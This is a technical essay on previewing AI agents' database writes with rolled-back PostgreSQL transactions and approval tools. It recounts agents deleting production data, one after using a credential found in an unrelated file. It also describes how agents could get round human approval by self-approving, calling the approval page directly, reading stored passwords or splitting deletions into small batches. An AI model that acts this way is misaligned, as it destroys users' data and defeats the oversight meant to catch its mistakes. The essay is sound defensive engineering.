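# Rolled-back transactions as previews of database writes by AI agents

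## Transactions, agents with write access, and the idea of a preview

A rolled-back preview shows what a change to a database would do before anyone makes it permanent. A program runs the real statement inside a transaction, records what happened to the data, and then cancels the transaction, which undoes the changes. People who maintain databases by hand have long worked this way. An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks each action and carries it out with software tools. The method suits agents because one with write access can damage a lot of data with one short line of SQL, the language of relational databases.

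### Commit, rollback and autocommit

The standard example of a transaction is a bank transfer. One statement takes 200 euros out of Ada's account and a second adds them to Ben's, and a crash between the two must not leave the money missing. *Transactions*, a chapter in the manual of the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, defines a transaction as several steps bundled into one all-or-nothing operation. The command BEGIN opens a transaction, COMMIT ends it and keeps all its changes, and ROLLBACK ends it and discards them. Course material from Aalto University describes a rollback as a return to the state before BEGIN. That is true of the rows in the tables, but a rollback doesn't restore some other things, such as the counters that hand out numbers for new rows, and this causes much of the trouble with previews.

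Most statements run without an explicit BEGIN. PostgreSQL wraps each of these in its own transaction and commits it as soon as it succeeds, a behaviour known as autocommit. Some client libraries add their own BEGIN and COMMIT. If a preview loses its BEGIN under autocommit, the DELETE commits immediately, and the ROLLBACK that follows only produces a warning that no transaction is in progress.

SQL statements that change rows (INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE) are called data manipulation language, or DML. Statements that change the structure of the database (CREATE, ALTER, DROP) are called data definition language, or DDL. Every major relational database can roll back DML, but support for rolling back DDL varies. PostgreSQL can roll back a DROP TABLE, whereas MySQL and Oracle commit most structural changes automatically.

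Other users of a PostgreSQL database can't see the change until it is committed. The SQL standard defines a weak isolation level, Read Uncommitted, at which one session may read another's uncommitted changes, but PostgreSQL does not implement it, according to a course by Postgres Pro, a company that develops PostgreSQL. If a session is set to Read Uncommitted, PostgreSQL applies the stricter Read Committed instead. MySQL and SQL Server offer Read Uncommitted, so a sales report run at that level during a preview could leave out deleted rows that the rollback is about to restore.

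The session that made the change, however, sees it immediately. A preview depends on this difference, because the tool can query the database inside the transaction as it would look afterwards while the shop's customers continue to use it as it was. The preview can still affect them. Another session that tries to update a row the preview has deleted must wait for the rollback, and the old and new row versions that PostgreSQL keeps side by side take up space.

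### How an agent reaches the database

A language model only produces text, some of which is tool calls. A tool call consists of a tool's name and its arguments, for instance `execute_sql` with a DELETE statement as a string. Many agents send these calls to an MCP server, a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, which is an open standard for connecting models to outside software. The server connects to the database under a role, an account whose privileges determine which tables it may read or change. It sends the SQL to the database and returns the result to the model as text. *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this kind from Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases. The tool, `query_logs`, lets a coding agent run read-only SQL on a project's logs.

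A tool for writing works the same way but uses a role with more permissions. The server is the natural place to add BEGIN before the agent's SQL and ROLLBACK after it, since the SQL has to pass through the server anyway. A read-only role won't work because the preview runs the actual DELETE and needs permission to delete. The role therefore can't prevent the loss of the orders if the rollback doesn't happen.

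### A shop and its cancelled orders

The following example is constructed. A shop keeps 50,000 customers, 60,000 orders and 96,000 order items in a PostgreSQL database with three tables:

```sql
CREATE TABLE customers (
  id    bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
  email text NOT NULL
);

CREATE TABLE orders (
  id          bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id bigint NOT NULL REFERENCES customers (id),
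  status      text NOT NULL
);

CREATE TABLE order_items (
  id       bigint GENERATED ALWAYS AS IDENTITY PRIMARY KEY,
  order_id bigint NOT NULL REFERENCES orders (id) ON DELETE CASCADE,
  product  text NOT NULL
);
```

The REFERENCES clauses define foreign keys, rules that tie a row in one table to a row in another. Every order must belong to an existing customer, and every item to an existing order. ON DELETE CASCADE means that when someone deletes an order, the database deletes its items too. The key from orders to customers has no such clause, so the database returns an error if someone tries to delete a customer who still has orders.

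The shop's owner asks an agent to clear out the cancelled orders, of which there are 13,200. The smallest possible preview looks like this, with PostgreSQL's answers as comments:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
-- DELETE 13200
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;
-- 46800
ROLLBACK;
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;
-- 60000
```

In a preview transaction like this one, the agent's real statement runs, the tool records its effect, and the rollback discards the changes. A second session that counted the orders during the transaction would have found 60,000. The `DELETE 13200` result counts only the orders, not the items deleted with them, so a tool has to look for those items separately to report them.

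Appwrite, which makes backend software for app developers, recommends the same habit in its documentation for maintenance SQL typed by hand. It also describes how PostgreSQL handles a failed statement. If an UPDATE would break a table's rule against negative account balances, PostgreSQL reports the error and rejects every further statement until someone rolls back. A preview therefore reveals many errors as well as effects. For example, the owner who previews the deletion of a customer with open orders sees the foreign key error.

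### Valid SQL with the wrong scope

An error message is the easy case. The more dangerous statement runs perfectly well and affects the wrong rows. Suppose the agent first copies the numbers of the cancelled orders into a working table, `to_delete`, whose only column is named `order_id`, and then writes:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM to_delete);
```

The table `to_delete` has no column `id`, so SQL takes `id` from the outer query's table, `orders`, and the condition compares each order's number with itself. As long as `to_delete` contains at least one row, the condition holds for every order. PostgreSQL raises no error and deletes all 60,000. The statement looks right to a person skimming it, but a preview that reports 60,000 deletions when the owner expected about 13,000 makes the mistake hard to overlook.

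Simpler checks are possible, but they miss some of the DELETE's effects. PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command shows the planned steps for a statement and an estimated number of rows without running the statement. The estimate comes from sampled statistics and rules of thumb, so it can be far off, and for a DELETE it leaves out the order items that the cascade will remove. Counting the rows that match the same condition would also have given 60,000, and is a sensible check for a plain DELETE. But the count leaves out the cascade, any other changes the database makes automatically, and errors from violated rules. Someone must also rewrite the DELETE as a SELECT, and if the agent does this, it may well use the condition it intended instead of the one in the DELETE.

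The agent's own summary is an even weaker guide. The same model wrote the SQL, so any misunderstanding in the statement is likely to reappear in a summary such as "deletes the orders listed in `to_delete`". Agents also misreport what they have already done. The coding agent of Replit, a platform for building software, wiped a user's database in July 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted the user as saying that he should have challenged the agent's account of the deletion, because it was wrong.

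Database researchers have begun to treat this mismatch as a problem of its own. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) note that a language model's plan can run without a syntax error and still diverge from what the user intended, for example because the agent chose the wrong tool or relied on outdated observations. They ran several agents three times each on ten data-analysis tasks and found substantial variation between runs. The figures don't carry over to deletions from a live shop, which are a very different task, but the variation is still a reason to check each statement before it runs, regardless of what the agent produced for the same request before.

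After a preview, a person or a program with an explicit limit still has to compare the effect with the intention and approve it before the statement runs for real. If the shop also files orders awaiting a refund under "cancelled", for example, the preview still shows a count of 13,200, but the deletion would be a mistake.

### Two deletions in 2026 that a preview would not have seen

A rolled-back transaction can preview a destructive step only if the previewing tool receives that step as SQL, which did not happen in the two best-known agent deletions of 2026.

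PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental companies. On 24 April, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to call the API of Railway, the company's cloud provider. Crane had created that token to manage domain names. The call took nine seconds and deleted the storage volume that held the database, along with the backups on the same volume.

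As with the `to_delete` statement, the command was valid but its scope was larger than the agent assumed. The agent later attributed the deletion to a guess that the call would affect only staging. That explanation is more text from the same model, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. The request itself, however, is on record. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab reproduces it as a web call named `volumeDelete` with the volume's identifier. PostgreSQL never received a statement, so a preview tool in front of the database would have had nothing to run or roll back.

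Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, although early reports, including Techzine's, said months of it were permanently lost. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's confirmation of 27 April. Safeguards at the provider and limits on the token would have helped beforehand. Railway's dashboard already let customers undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, but its API did not. Railway closed that gap within days, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026). Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replies that tokens for a single project or environment did exist, but concedes that Railway did not make it obvious which kind to choose, so the easiest path led to a token that gave access to the whole account.

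The July case is closer to SQL but less certain. A developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's tool Claude Code, had wiped his entire database within ten minutes. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July and uses the word "reportedly", which seems fair because the details come from the developer's own post. The most complete retelling is Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), whose Russian title quotes the agent: "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." The developer had connected the agent directly to the live Supabase database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and repair the schema on its own. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database toolkit Prisma that compares two versions of a schema and prints the difference. To do so, Prisma can use a shadow database, a disposable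 second database in which it replays all past schema changes. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database.

Prisma empties a shadow database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt, as Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* on the company's blog. Here it dropped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated folder of schema changes. The database lost its users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables were not recreated even as empty tables, because the old folder did not include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

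The destructive step must have reached the server as SQL, since Prisma had only a database connection to work with. But Prisma generated that SQL itself and sent it over its own connection. A transaction covers only the connection that opened it, so one opened by the agent's tools would not have covered this step. A reviewer who had asked to approve the agent's commands would have seen a request to compute a difference, which sounds like a preview.

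Madden argues that most data loss caused by agents comes from a few such schema commands. He gives no count, and his post advertises a new version of Prisma that doesn't use the shadow database, so the actual proportion is unknown. He also argues, more convincingly, that no tool can stop a process that holds the production credentials from opening a connection and running any command. A preview therefore protects a database only if the agent has no other way to access it, so the MCP server should hold the credentials and the agent should not be able to get them.

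A preview of deleting the 13,200 cancelled orders can go wrong in three ways. First, the statement may not stay inside the transaction. If the agent's SQL contains its own COMMIT, the orders are permanently deleted before the tool runs ROLLBACK. Second, the rollback may not undo everything. It restores the orders, but it cannot recall emails that the database sent to customers while the DELETE was running. Third, the commit may delete more orders than the preview showed, because the owner may take an hour to approve the deletion while customers go on cancelling orders.

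## How a preview-and-approve tool works

Someone previewing a deletion by hand has to remember the ROLLBACK, then run exactly the same statement again to make the deletion permanent. A tool for agents has to enforce both steps. *sw-postgres-mcp*, an open-source MCP server for PostgreSQL, does this, and its documentation gives the default limits and the reasons for them. One person maintains the small project, and a package directory listed 312 weekly downloads for version 0.3.1, from August 2026.

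### From the agent's call to the rollback

The server offers the agent eight tools. Three only read data, and four (`delete_rows`, `insert_rows`, `update_rows` and `run_migration`) preview a change and always roll it back. Only `execute_plan` commits anything, and it accepts only a statement the agent has already previewed.

The reading tools connect under one database role and the writing tools under another. The reading role may only run SELECT, so PostgreSQL rejects a DELETE sent through a reading tool. Filters that search the SQL text for writes are easy to get wrong. For example, `WITH x AS (DELETE FROM orders RETURNING *) SELECT * FROM x` ends in a SELECT but deletes every order. The server also keeps a list of tables the writing tools may change, which is empty until the operator fills it in.

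To clear out the shop's cancelled orders, the agent calls `delete_rows` with arguments like these:

```json
{
  "table": "orders",
  "where": "status = $1",
  "params": ["cancelled"],
  "reason": "owner asked to clear out cancelled orders"
}
```

The server assembles the statement and runs it in a preview transaction:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = $1 RETURNING *;
ROLLBACK;
```

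The server sends the value `cancelled` separately from the SQL text, so PostgreSQL won't interpret a stray quotation mark in a value as SQL. RETURNING makes PostgreSQL send back the deleted rows, and the server keeps a count of them and a small sample.

The agent still writes the condition in SQL and may get it wrong. If it leaves the condition out, the server rejects the call unless the agent also passes `confirm_full_table: true`. The agent can set that argument itself, so the guard mostly catches accidental omissions. It wouldn't catch the `to_delete` mistake, because that statement has a WHERE clause, but the row count would reveal it.

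### The plan token

After the rollback, the server returns the count, the sample, the exact statement with its parameters, and a plan token. The agent must pass the token and the same statement and parameters to `execute_plan` to actually run the deletion. This second run is called the replay.

The server ties each token to a SHA-256 hash of the statement and its parameters. SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that give the same number. When the agent calls `execute_plan`, the server computes the hash again from the statement and parameters in the call. If the new hash differs from the one from the preview, the server returns the error `STATEMENT_MISMATCH` and runs nothing.

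Without this link, an agent could preview the deletion of one order and use the token to delete all 60,000. *pgops-mcp*, another PostgreSQL server for agents, had a bug of this kind. Its developer found in attack tests that a token for a statement the server had refused also worked for a different statement.

A matching hash shows only that the text is the same, and the same text can have a different effect an hour later. When *sw-postgres-mcp* replays a deletion or update, it therefore also checks that the statement still affects the same rows. It accepts each token only once.

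### What the limits do to 13,200 orders

The row count from the preview determines what happens next:

| Rows affected | Result under the default settings |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 | The token works at once, and no human sees the change |
| 101 to 10,000 | The token works only after a human approves |
| More than 10,000 | The server issues no token, and nobody can approve the statement |

The lower limit means people don't have to approve every small correction. The upper limit is for statements so large that the server treats them as mistakes. Both limits use the row count from the rolled-back run. To explain why, the documentation gives the example of a statement that affects 40,000 rows when EXPLAIN estimated 80. A limit based on the estimate would let the statement through without approval.

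Deleting the 13,200 cancelled orders exceeds the upper limit, so the agent gets the error `HARD_MAX_ROWS_EXCEEDED`. The shop's figures come from the tool's demo database, where the developer included that many cancelled orders to trigger this refusal. The project's tests also check the limits against data from the generator that produced the demo database.

The agent is then supposed to narrow the statement, for example by adding `AND id <= 30000` to the condition. If the cancellations are spread evenly over the order numbers, the new statement matches about 6,600 orders and goes to a human for approval. A second statement covers the rest. This makes the review a little harder, because the owner expected a number near 13,200 and now sees two smaller ones.

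A worse way to narrow the deletion is to split it into batches. The limits apply to each statement separately, so an agent could delete all 13,200 orders in 132 batches of 100 without ever needing approval. It could do this without malice, because it would be following the error message's instruction to use a smaller statement, and database administrators commonly delete in batches. A limit on the total number of rows per session or per hour would prevent this. For a one-off job like the shop's, the operator can also raise the upper limit to 15,000, restart the server and let the owner approve the whole deletion at once.

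Row counts are a rough measure of harm. An UPDATE that changes one row of payment settings can cost a shop more than losing its records of cancelled orders, but it would run without approval.

The write connections also have a 10-second statement timeout. PostgreSQL cancels any statement that runs longer, so a badly written DELETE can't keep rows locked for minutes. The timeout may also cancel a large but correct deletion.

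### Keeping the agent away from the approval

For the 6,600 orders, the agent calls `execute_plan`, and the call waits while a human opens a web page that the server hosts on the same machine. The page shows the statement, the agent's stated reason, the row count and the sample rows, with buttons to approve or reject. If the human approves, the server runs the DELETE again and commits it. If the human rejects, the token becomes permanently invalid, and the agent receives the human's explanation as an error message.

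None of the agent's eight tools can approve a plan. The documentation mentions that the developer earlier had to close a "self-approval hole" involving a tool named `approve_plan`. If an agent can call such a tool, the approval step adds no protection, because the same model that misunderstood the task also approves the plan.

Even with the tool removed, a coding agent that can run shell commands could have sent the approval request itself. The approval page accepts ordinary web requests from the same machine, and in version 0.3.1 a request needed little more than the plan token, which the agent already had. In the newer *sw-postgres-mcp* documentation, jpka explains that version 0.4.0 closed this route by requiring a second token, which the server generates at each start and prints to its error output.

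An agent that can read that output could still find the second token. The sample configuration is a bigger weakness because it stores the writing role's database password in a plain text file. An agent that opens this file can connect to PostgreSQL directly and skip the preview. This is a realistic worry, since the agent at PocketOS found its token in an unrelated file. The approval page is out of the agent's reach only if the server runs under an account whose files and logs the agent can't read.

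*Interdict*, a Python tool with a similar purpose, has the same weak point. It gives the agent an approval tool that works only with an operator token "which the agent never sees", but the setup instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex put that token in Codex's own configuration file. *pgops-mcp* instead asks the user to confirm through the client program, using a Model Context Protocol feature called elicitation. If the client doesn't support elicitation, the server uses a confirmation token. If the tool's reply includes that token and reaches the agent, the agent can confirm its own request.

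*sw-postgres-mcp* also writes every preview, approval, rejection and execution to a log table. The writing role may add entries but may not change or delete them. To protect personal data, the log records only the type and length of each parameter. For the shop's deletion, it would contain `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = $1` and a note that the parameter was nine characters of text. That entry would not show whether the agent deleted "cancelled" or "delivered" orders, because both words have nine letters. Someone investigating a mistaken deletion would have to rely on the agent's stated reason.

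### Sixty seconds to decide

By default, a plan token expires after 60 seconds. That is enough time for an agent to preview a change to 20 rows and execute it immediately, but very little for a human who has to notice the request, open the page, read the statement, look through the sample and decide. Expired plans disappear from the page. If the shop's owner is at lunch, the agent has to start over with a new preview, and PostgreSQL deletes and restores the 6,600 orders again. Even if she is at her desk, the short limit gives her a reason to approve the change before reading it.

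The operator can let plans last longer, but the preview then gets older before anyone acts on it. On a busy table, more rows will change in that time, so the check for changed rows will reject more of the replays that a human has just approved. Insertions and migrations don't have that check, so a stale preview can lead to a commit without any warning. A longer life also lets the agent use an approval long after the human gave it. The server keeps its plans in memory, so a restart deletes every pending request.

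By contrast, previews in *mcp postgres*, a server that previews writes with EXPLAIN only, stay valid for five minutes by default. I expect most human reviewers would need at least that long for a deletion of this size.

It might be better to let the request wait for hours and have the server run a fresh preview when the reviewer opens it. The reviewer would then see current numbers, and the gap between preview and replay would shrink to the time it takes to read them.

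### Why migrations always need approval

A migration is a change to the structure of a database, made with DDL. PostgreSQL can roll back DDL, which is called transactional DDL, so `run_migration` can preview migrations the same way. But the row limits don't help here, because DROP TABLE has no RETURNING clause and the server reports zero affected rows whether the table is empty or holds 96,000 order items.

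The server therefore sends every migration to a human. The developer hard-coded this rule in the tool, so neither an argument from the agent nor a badly chosen row limit can switch it off. The approval page shows the affected table's name instead of the count. The server accepts only one statement at a time. It rejects DROP INDEX because that statement doesn't name the index's table, so the server can't check the table against the list of permitted tables.

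The preview is less useful for a migration than for a DELETE, though it does reveal errors. For example, `DROP TABLE customers` fails because the orders table has a foreign key to it. But `DROP TABLE order_items` succeeds, and the reviewer sees only the statement, the table's name and a count of zero affected rows. A tool could easily count the table's rows before running the statement, and for a DROP TABLE that count would be the most useful information on the page.

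### Replaying, holding open, or checking before the commit

Rolling back the preview and running the statement again later is one of three ways to connect a preview with the real write. It suits human approval because the database holds no locks while someone reviews the change, and a lost connection or forgotten request does no damage. However, the statement runs twice, and the data may have changed in between.

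A tool can also hold the transaction open. It runs the DELETE once, waits for the human's decision, and then issues a COMMIT or a ROLLBACK. *GoEX* (2024), a research system for running actions that a language model proposes, uses database transactions similarly, executing the operation before the user commits or undoes it. The advantage is that the DELETE runs only once, so the commit deletes exactly the rows that the owner saw deleted. If the connection breaks, PostgreSQL rolls back automatically.

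But the transaction keeps its locks until the owner approves or rejects the changes. If the owner is at lunch, a customer service employee who tries to reopen one of the cancelled orders has to wait until the owner returns. The design is therefore a poor fit for a live shop, though it works well on a test copy of the database or for an administrator who decides within seconds.

Holding a transaction open also doesn't guarantee that a human decides whether to commit it. The server that Teja-sudo describes in *postgres-mcp-server* has separate tools to begin, commit and roll back a transaction, and the agent calls all of them. This usefully lets the agent inspect its work before committing, but the agent is again approving its own writes.

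The remaining option is to check the effect inside the transaction that will commit. *pgmcp* (2026), a Go package by the developer rickchristie, does this with after-query hooks, which are small programs that the operator writes. The server runs the agent's statement, passes the result to the hook, and commits if the hook accepts it. If the hook rejects the result, crashes or takes too long, the server rolls back.

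The documentation includes a hook that rejects any write affecting more than 1,000 rows:

```go
if result.RowsAffected > h.MaxRows {
    return nil, fmt.Errorf("rejected: ...")
}
return result, nil
```

For the shop, this hook would roll back the deletion of 13,200 orders and tell the agent to use a more specific condition. (The sample program around it also opens the database in read-only mode, so anyone who copies it has to change that setting before the hook has any writes to check.)

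The statement runs only once, and no one else can change the deleted rows between the check and the commit. A program can also finish the check in milliseconds, so the locks are held only slightly longer than the statement takes. But someone has to write the condition in advance. A hook can compare a count with a limit, but it can't account for the shop filing orders awaiting a refund under "cancelled" unless its author thought of that. And if the hook waited for a human, the transaction would stay open and keep all its locks.

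For the cancelled orders, replay seems the best choice because the owner's judgement matters and the deletion isn't urgent. For hundreds of small, routine corrections a day, a check before the commit makes more sense. A tool can combine the two by having a human approve the preview and a program check the replay before it commits. The changed-row check in *sw-postgres-mcp* already does something similar.

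### Other tools with a preview

Several other projects offer previews, and they differ most in what determines whether a write is previewed. *sw-postgres-mcp* previews every write. *Interdict* parses each statement and checks it against a set of rules. It runs ordinary statements directly, blocks some outright, and simulates only the risky writes in a rolled-back transaction. This reduces the load, but a statement that the rules wrongly class as harmless runs without a preview.

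Teja-sudo's server lets the agent decide whether to preview a write. Its dry-run tool, documented under *mutation_dry_run*, runs an INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE and rolls it back. It returns more detail than the others, including rows before and after the change and PostgreSQL's full error information. The server also has an `execute_sql` tool that can write directly in the default access mode. An agent that is sure of its statement, as it would be with the `to_delete` mistake, can skip the dry run.

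The server mcp-sql has a preview mode that executes a change and immediately rolls it back, according to the developer's announcement, *Safe database access for AI agents* (its-a-new-world, 2026). The server also asks the user for permission when a query needs rights that the agent doesn't have. *pgops-mcp* calls its `migration.plan` tool a dry run, but its examples show an analysis of locks and estimated durations, which doesn't require running the migration.

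| Tool | What starts the preview | What it returns | Limit on run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *sw-postgres-mcp* | Any write | Exact count, sample rows, plan token | 10 seconds per statement |
| *Interdict* | A write that its rules class as risky | Exact count | Statement and lock timeouts |
| `mutation_dry_run` (Teja-sudo) | The agent's own choice | Exact count, errors, 10 sample rows by default and at most 20 | 30 seconds by default |
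| `migration.plan` (*pgops-mcp*) | A request to plan a migration | Locks, risk, estimated duration, safer alternative | Several levels of timeout |
| mcp-sql (its-a-new-world) | A query in preview mode | The changes the query would make | None stated |

Some tools ask for approval without running the write first. Tabularis' *MCP Approval Gates* shows a human the SQL and its EXPLAIN plan, and the human can approve, edit or deny it. This avoids the locks and side effects of a real run, but the reviewer of the shop's deletion would see an estimate instead of the actual count. *postgres mcp* uses EXPLAIN ANALYZE, which executes the statement and gives the agent measured figures for each step of the plan. The server always rolls such a write back.

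These are small projects, and the claims about them come from their own developers. When mcp-sql was announced, its repository had seven commits. *Interdict* is labeled a "developer preview", and its developer reports that it blocked all 40 dangerous statements in its test collection. Those 40 aren't a random sample of the dangerous statements agents write, and even if they were, a tool that misses 7 percent of such statements would still pass the test about one time in twenty. Teja-sudo includes a review that scores it 9.5 out of 10, but the reviewer is Claude Code, and the developer added features in response to its feedback. The attack tests of *pgops-mcp* are more persuasive, mainly because they found real bugs, including the token that worked for the wrong statement and a read-only access token that could call the writing tool.

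## Reading the effect of an uncommitted write

When the agent deletes the 13,200 cancelled orders in a preview transaction, PostgreSQL returns `DELETE 13200`, but the statement has deleted 34,320 rows. The count leaves out the 21,120 order items in those orders (1.6 per order), which the ON DELETE CASCADE clause also deletes. An owner who sees only the row count and a sample of deleted orders misses more than half of the deleted rows.

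The missing part is easy to find if the tool looks for it. PostgreSQL carries out the cascade as part of the DELETE and never postpones it to the commit, so the preview transaction contains the whole deletion. The available instruments give different answers:

| Instrument | Answer for the shop's deletion |
|---|---|
| Row count | 13,200 |
| RETURNING | The 13,200 deleted orders |
| SELECT before and after | Orders fall from 60,000 to 46,800, items from 96,000 to 74,880 |
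| Per-transaction table statistics | 13,200 deletions in `orders`, 21,120 in `order_items` |
| EXPLAIN | An estimate of the number of matching orders |
| EXPLAIN ANALYZE | 13,200 matching orders, 13,200 calls of the cascade |

### Row counts

Besides cascades, the row count leaves out the effects of triggers on other tables. A trigger is code that the database runs automatically when rows change.

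Triggers can also make the count too low even for the table named in the statement. PostgreSQL lets a BEFORE DELETE trigger cancel the deletion of individual rows, which are then left out of the count. Many applications use this for "soft deletes", in which the trigger marks the row as deleted instead of removing it. If the shop did this, the agent's statement would change 13,200 orders and PostgreSQL would report `DELETE 0`. A tool that skips approval when the count is low would let this change through.

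Databases differ in which rows they count for an UPDATE. Suppose the agent sets the status of the first 20,000 orders to "cancelled", and 4,400 of them already have that status. PostgreSQL reports 20,000 because it includes rows whose values stay the same. Raudsepp (2011), in *Document DELETE/UPDATE command tag vs triggers*, proposed a sentence for the manual to make this clear. MySQL's command-line client prints both numbers, 20,000 rows matched and 15,600 changed. A program connected to MySQL gets only the number of changed rows by default, but some client libraries, including the standard Java driver, request the number of matched rows instead. With an approval limit of 16,000 rows, the same statement could pass on one connection and fail on another.

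An INSERT can also overwrite existing data. With the clause ON CONFLICT DO UPDATE, PostgreSQL updates the existing row whenever a new one has the same key. The answer `INSERT 0 500` could mean 500 new rows, 500 overwritten ones or any mixture. (The zero is a leftover from an old feature.)

### RETURNING and OUTPUT

RETURNING gives the tool the affected rows themselves. Before version 18, an UPDATE could return only the new contents of a row, so a preview that also wanted the old status had to read it separately. As PostgreSQL's *Returning Data from Modified Rows* explains, a statement can now ask for both, with the prefixes `old` and `new`. For the update of 20,000 orders, a preview could group the changes:

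```sql
WITH changed AS (
  UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE id <= 20000
  RETURNING old.status AS old_status, new.status AS new_status
)
SELECT old_status, new_status, count(*)
FROM changed GROUP BY old_status, new_status;
-- cancelled | cancelled |  4400
-- paid      | cancelled |  1900
-- shipped   | cancelled | 13700
```

The owner would learn very little from the count of 20,000, but she would probably stop when she saw the 13,700 shipped orders. The database does the grouping, so the tool receives three lines instead of 20,000 rows.

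The old values also show whether an INSERT added a new row or overwrote an existing one. They are normally NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value, for a new row and filled in for an overwritten one. The draft release notes for version 19 (PostgreSQL, 2026) list a new clause, ON CONFLICT DO SELECT, which returns the existing row without changing it. A tool that measures a write by counting returned rows would then also count rows that the statement only read.

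If a trigger modifies a row before PostgreSQL stores it, RETURNING shows the modified version. It can also expose some soft deletes. Rewrite rules, an older PostgreSQL mechanism, can replace a DELETE with an UPDATE, and then the "new" values of the supposedly deleted row may not be NULL. But RETURNING never includes the order items, because they are in a different table.

SQL Server's equivalent is the OUTPUT clause, with the prefixes `deleted` and `inserted` for old and new values. It captures rows before ordinary triggers run, so it misses any changes those triggers make. If the table has an active trigger for that kind of statement, SQL Server can't send the output directly to the client, and the tool has to store it with OUTPUT INTO. A table variable is a good place to store the rows because, unlike a temporary table, it keeps them after a rollback. The tool can then roll back first,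 which releases the locks, and read the rows afterwards.

Oracle can return affected rows into program variables with RETURNING INTO. MySQL 8 has no such clause for DELETE, so a preview there has to select the matching rows before deleting them.

### Finding the order items

The most direct way to find the cascade is to count the items before and after:

```sql
BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL REPEATABLE READ;
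SELECT count(*) FROM order_items;               -- 96000
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';  -- DELETE 13200
SELECT count(*) FROM order_items;               -- 74880
ROLLBACK;
```

The isolation level in the first line matters on a busy database. Under PostgreSQL's default, Read Committed, each statement reads everything other sessions committed before it began. If customers bought 30 items between the two counts, the second count would be 74,910 and the cascade would seem to have deleted 21,090 items. Under Repeatable Read, the whole transaction reads from one snapshot, so the difference between the counts comes only from its own changes. But the DELETE fails if another session has changed one of the cancelled orders since the snapshot, and the tool has to start again.

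Counts also miss updates, which don't change the number of rows. And the tool has to identify which tables to count. It can look up foreign keys in PostgreSQL's system catalogue, the tables that describe the database's structure, but a trigger may write to any table.

Per-transaction statistics avoid this problem. PostgreSQL counts inserted, updated and deleted rows for every table. Most of its statistics views leave out a transaction that is still running, but PostgreSQL's *The Cumulative Statistics System* describes a group of views that show a transaction its own activity and update continuously. After the DELETE, the tool can run:

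```sql
SELECT relname, n_tup_ins, n_tup_upd, n_tup_del
FROM pg_stat_xact_user_tables
WHERE n_tup_ins + n_tup_upd + n_tup_del > 0;
-- orders      | 0 | 0 | 13200
-- order_items | 0 | 0 | 21120
```

The view is the best single check for unexpected effects because the tool doesn't need a list of tables in advance. If a trigger had written 13,200 entries to an audit log, the log would appear as a third line. The soft delete that produced `DELETE 0` would appear as 13,200 updates.

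One weakness of the view is that TRUNCATE, which empties a table without deleting its rows one by one, leaves the deletion counters at zero. `TRUNCATE orders CASCADE` would remove all 60,000 orders and all 96,000 items, but neither the statement's result nor the view would show how many rows were removed. The tool has to count them itself.

The view can also count rows from an earlier transaction. In *BUG #19439*, Kobau inserted one row in each of two consecutive transactions, and the second transaction's statistics showed two insertions. Xuneng Zhou, who investigated the report, found that a session collects its counts and passes them on to the shared statistics only at intervals. The view shows all the counts the session hasn't yet passed on, including those from earlier transactions. This always happens when a client sends both transactions in one message, and it can happen whenever a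 preview closely follows another write on the same connection.

Zhou reproduced the bug in version 13 and in the development version, and submitted a fix. The patch's entry, *pg_stat_xact_user_tables stat not currect during the transaction* (Zhou, 2026), shows that the only listed reviewer withdrew on 28 May 2026 and that the patch still needed review. Until the bug is fixed, a tool can read the counters right after BEGIN and subtract those values from later readings.

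### EXPLAIN and EXPLAIN ANALYZE

Plain EXPLAIN only estimates the number of matching orders, and the estimate can change whenever the database takes a new sample of the table. EXPLAIN also omits the cascade, because PostgreSQL implements it as an internal trigger that runs only when the database deletes an order.

Besides its dry run, Teja-sudo's server has a tool that returns only an estimated row count and up to 20 sample rows, without executing the write. The *mutation_preview* page in Glama's directory of MCP servers recommends the tool for checking destructive queries.

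EXPLAIN ANALYZE, by contrast, executes the statement. It discards any rows the statement would return and prints the plan with measured row counts and times. PostgreSQL's *EXPLAIN* warns that the statement runs and recommends putting BEGIN before a command that changes data and ROLLBACK after it, which creates a preview transaction. A filter that treats every statement beginning with EXPLAIN as harmless would let an agent delete the orders through EXPLAIN ANALYZE.

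With times and cost estimates switched off, the output for the shop looks like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
EXPLAIN (ANALYZE, COSTS OFF, TIMING OFF, SUMMARY OFF, BUFFERS OFF)
DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled';
-- Delete on orders (actual rows=0.00 loops=1)
--   ->  Seq Scan on orders (actual rows=13200.00 loops=1)
--         Filter: (status = 'cancelled'::text)
--         Rows Removed by Filter: 46800
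-- Trigger for constraint order_items_order_id_fkey: calls=13200
ROLLBACK;
```

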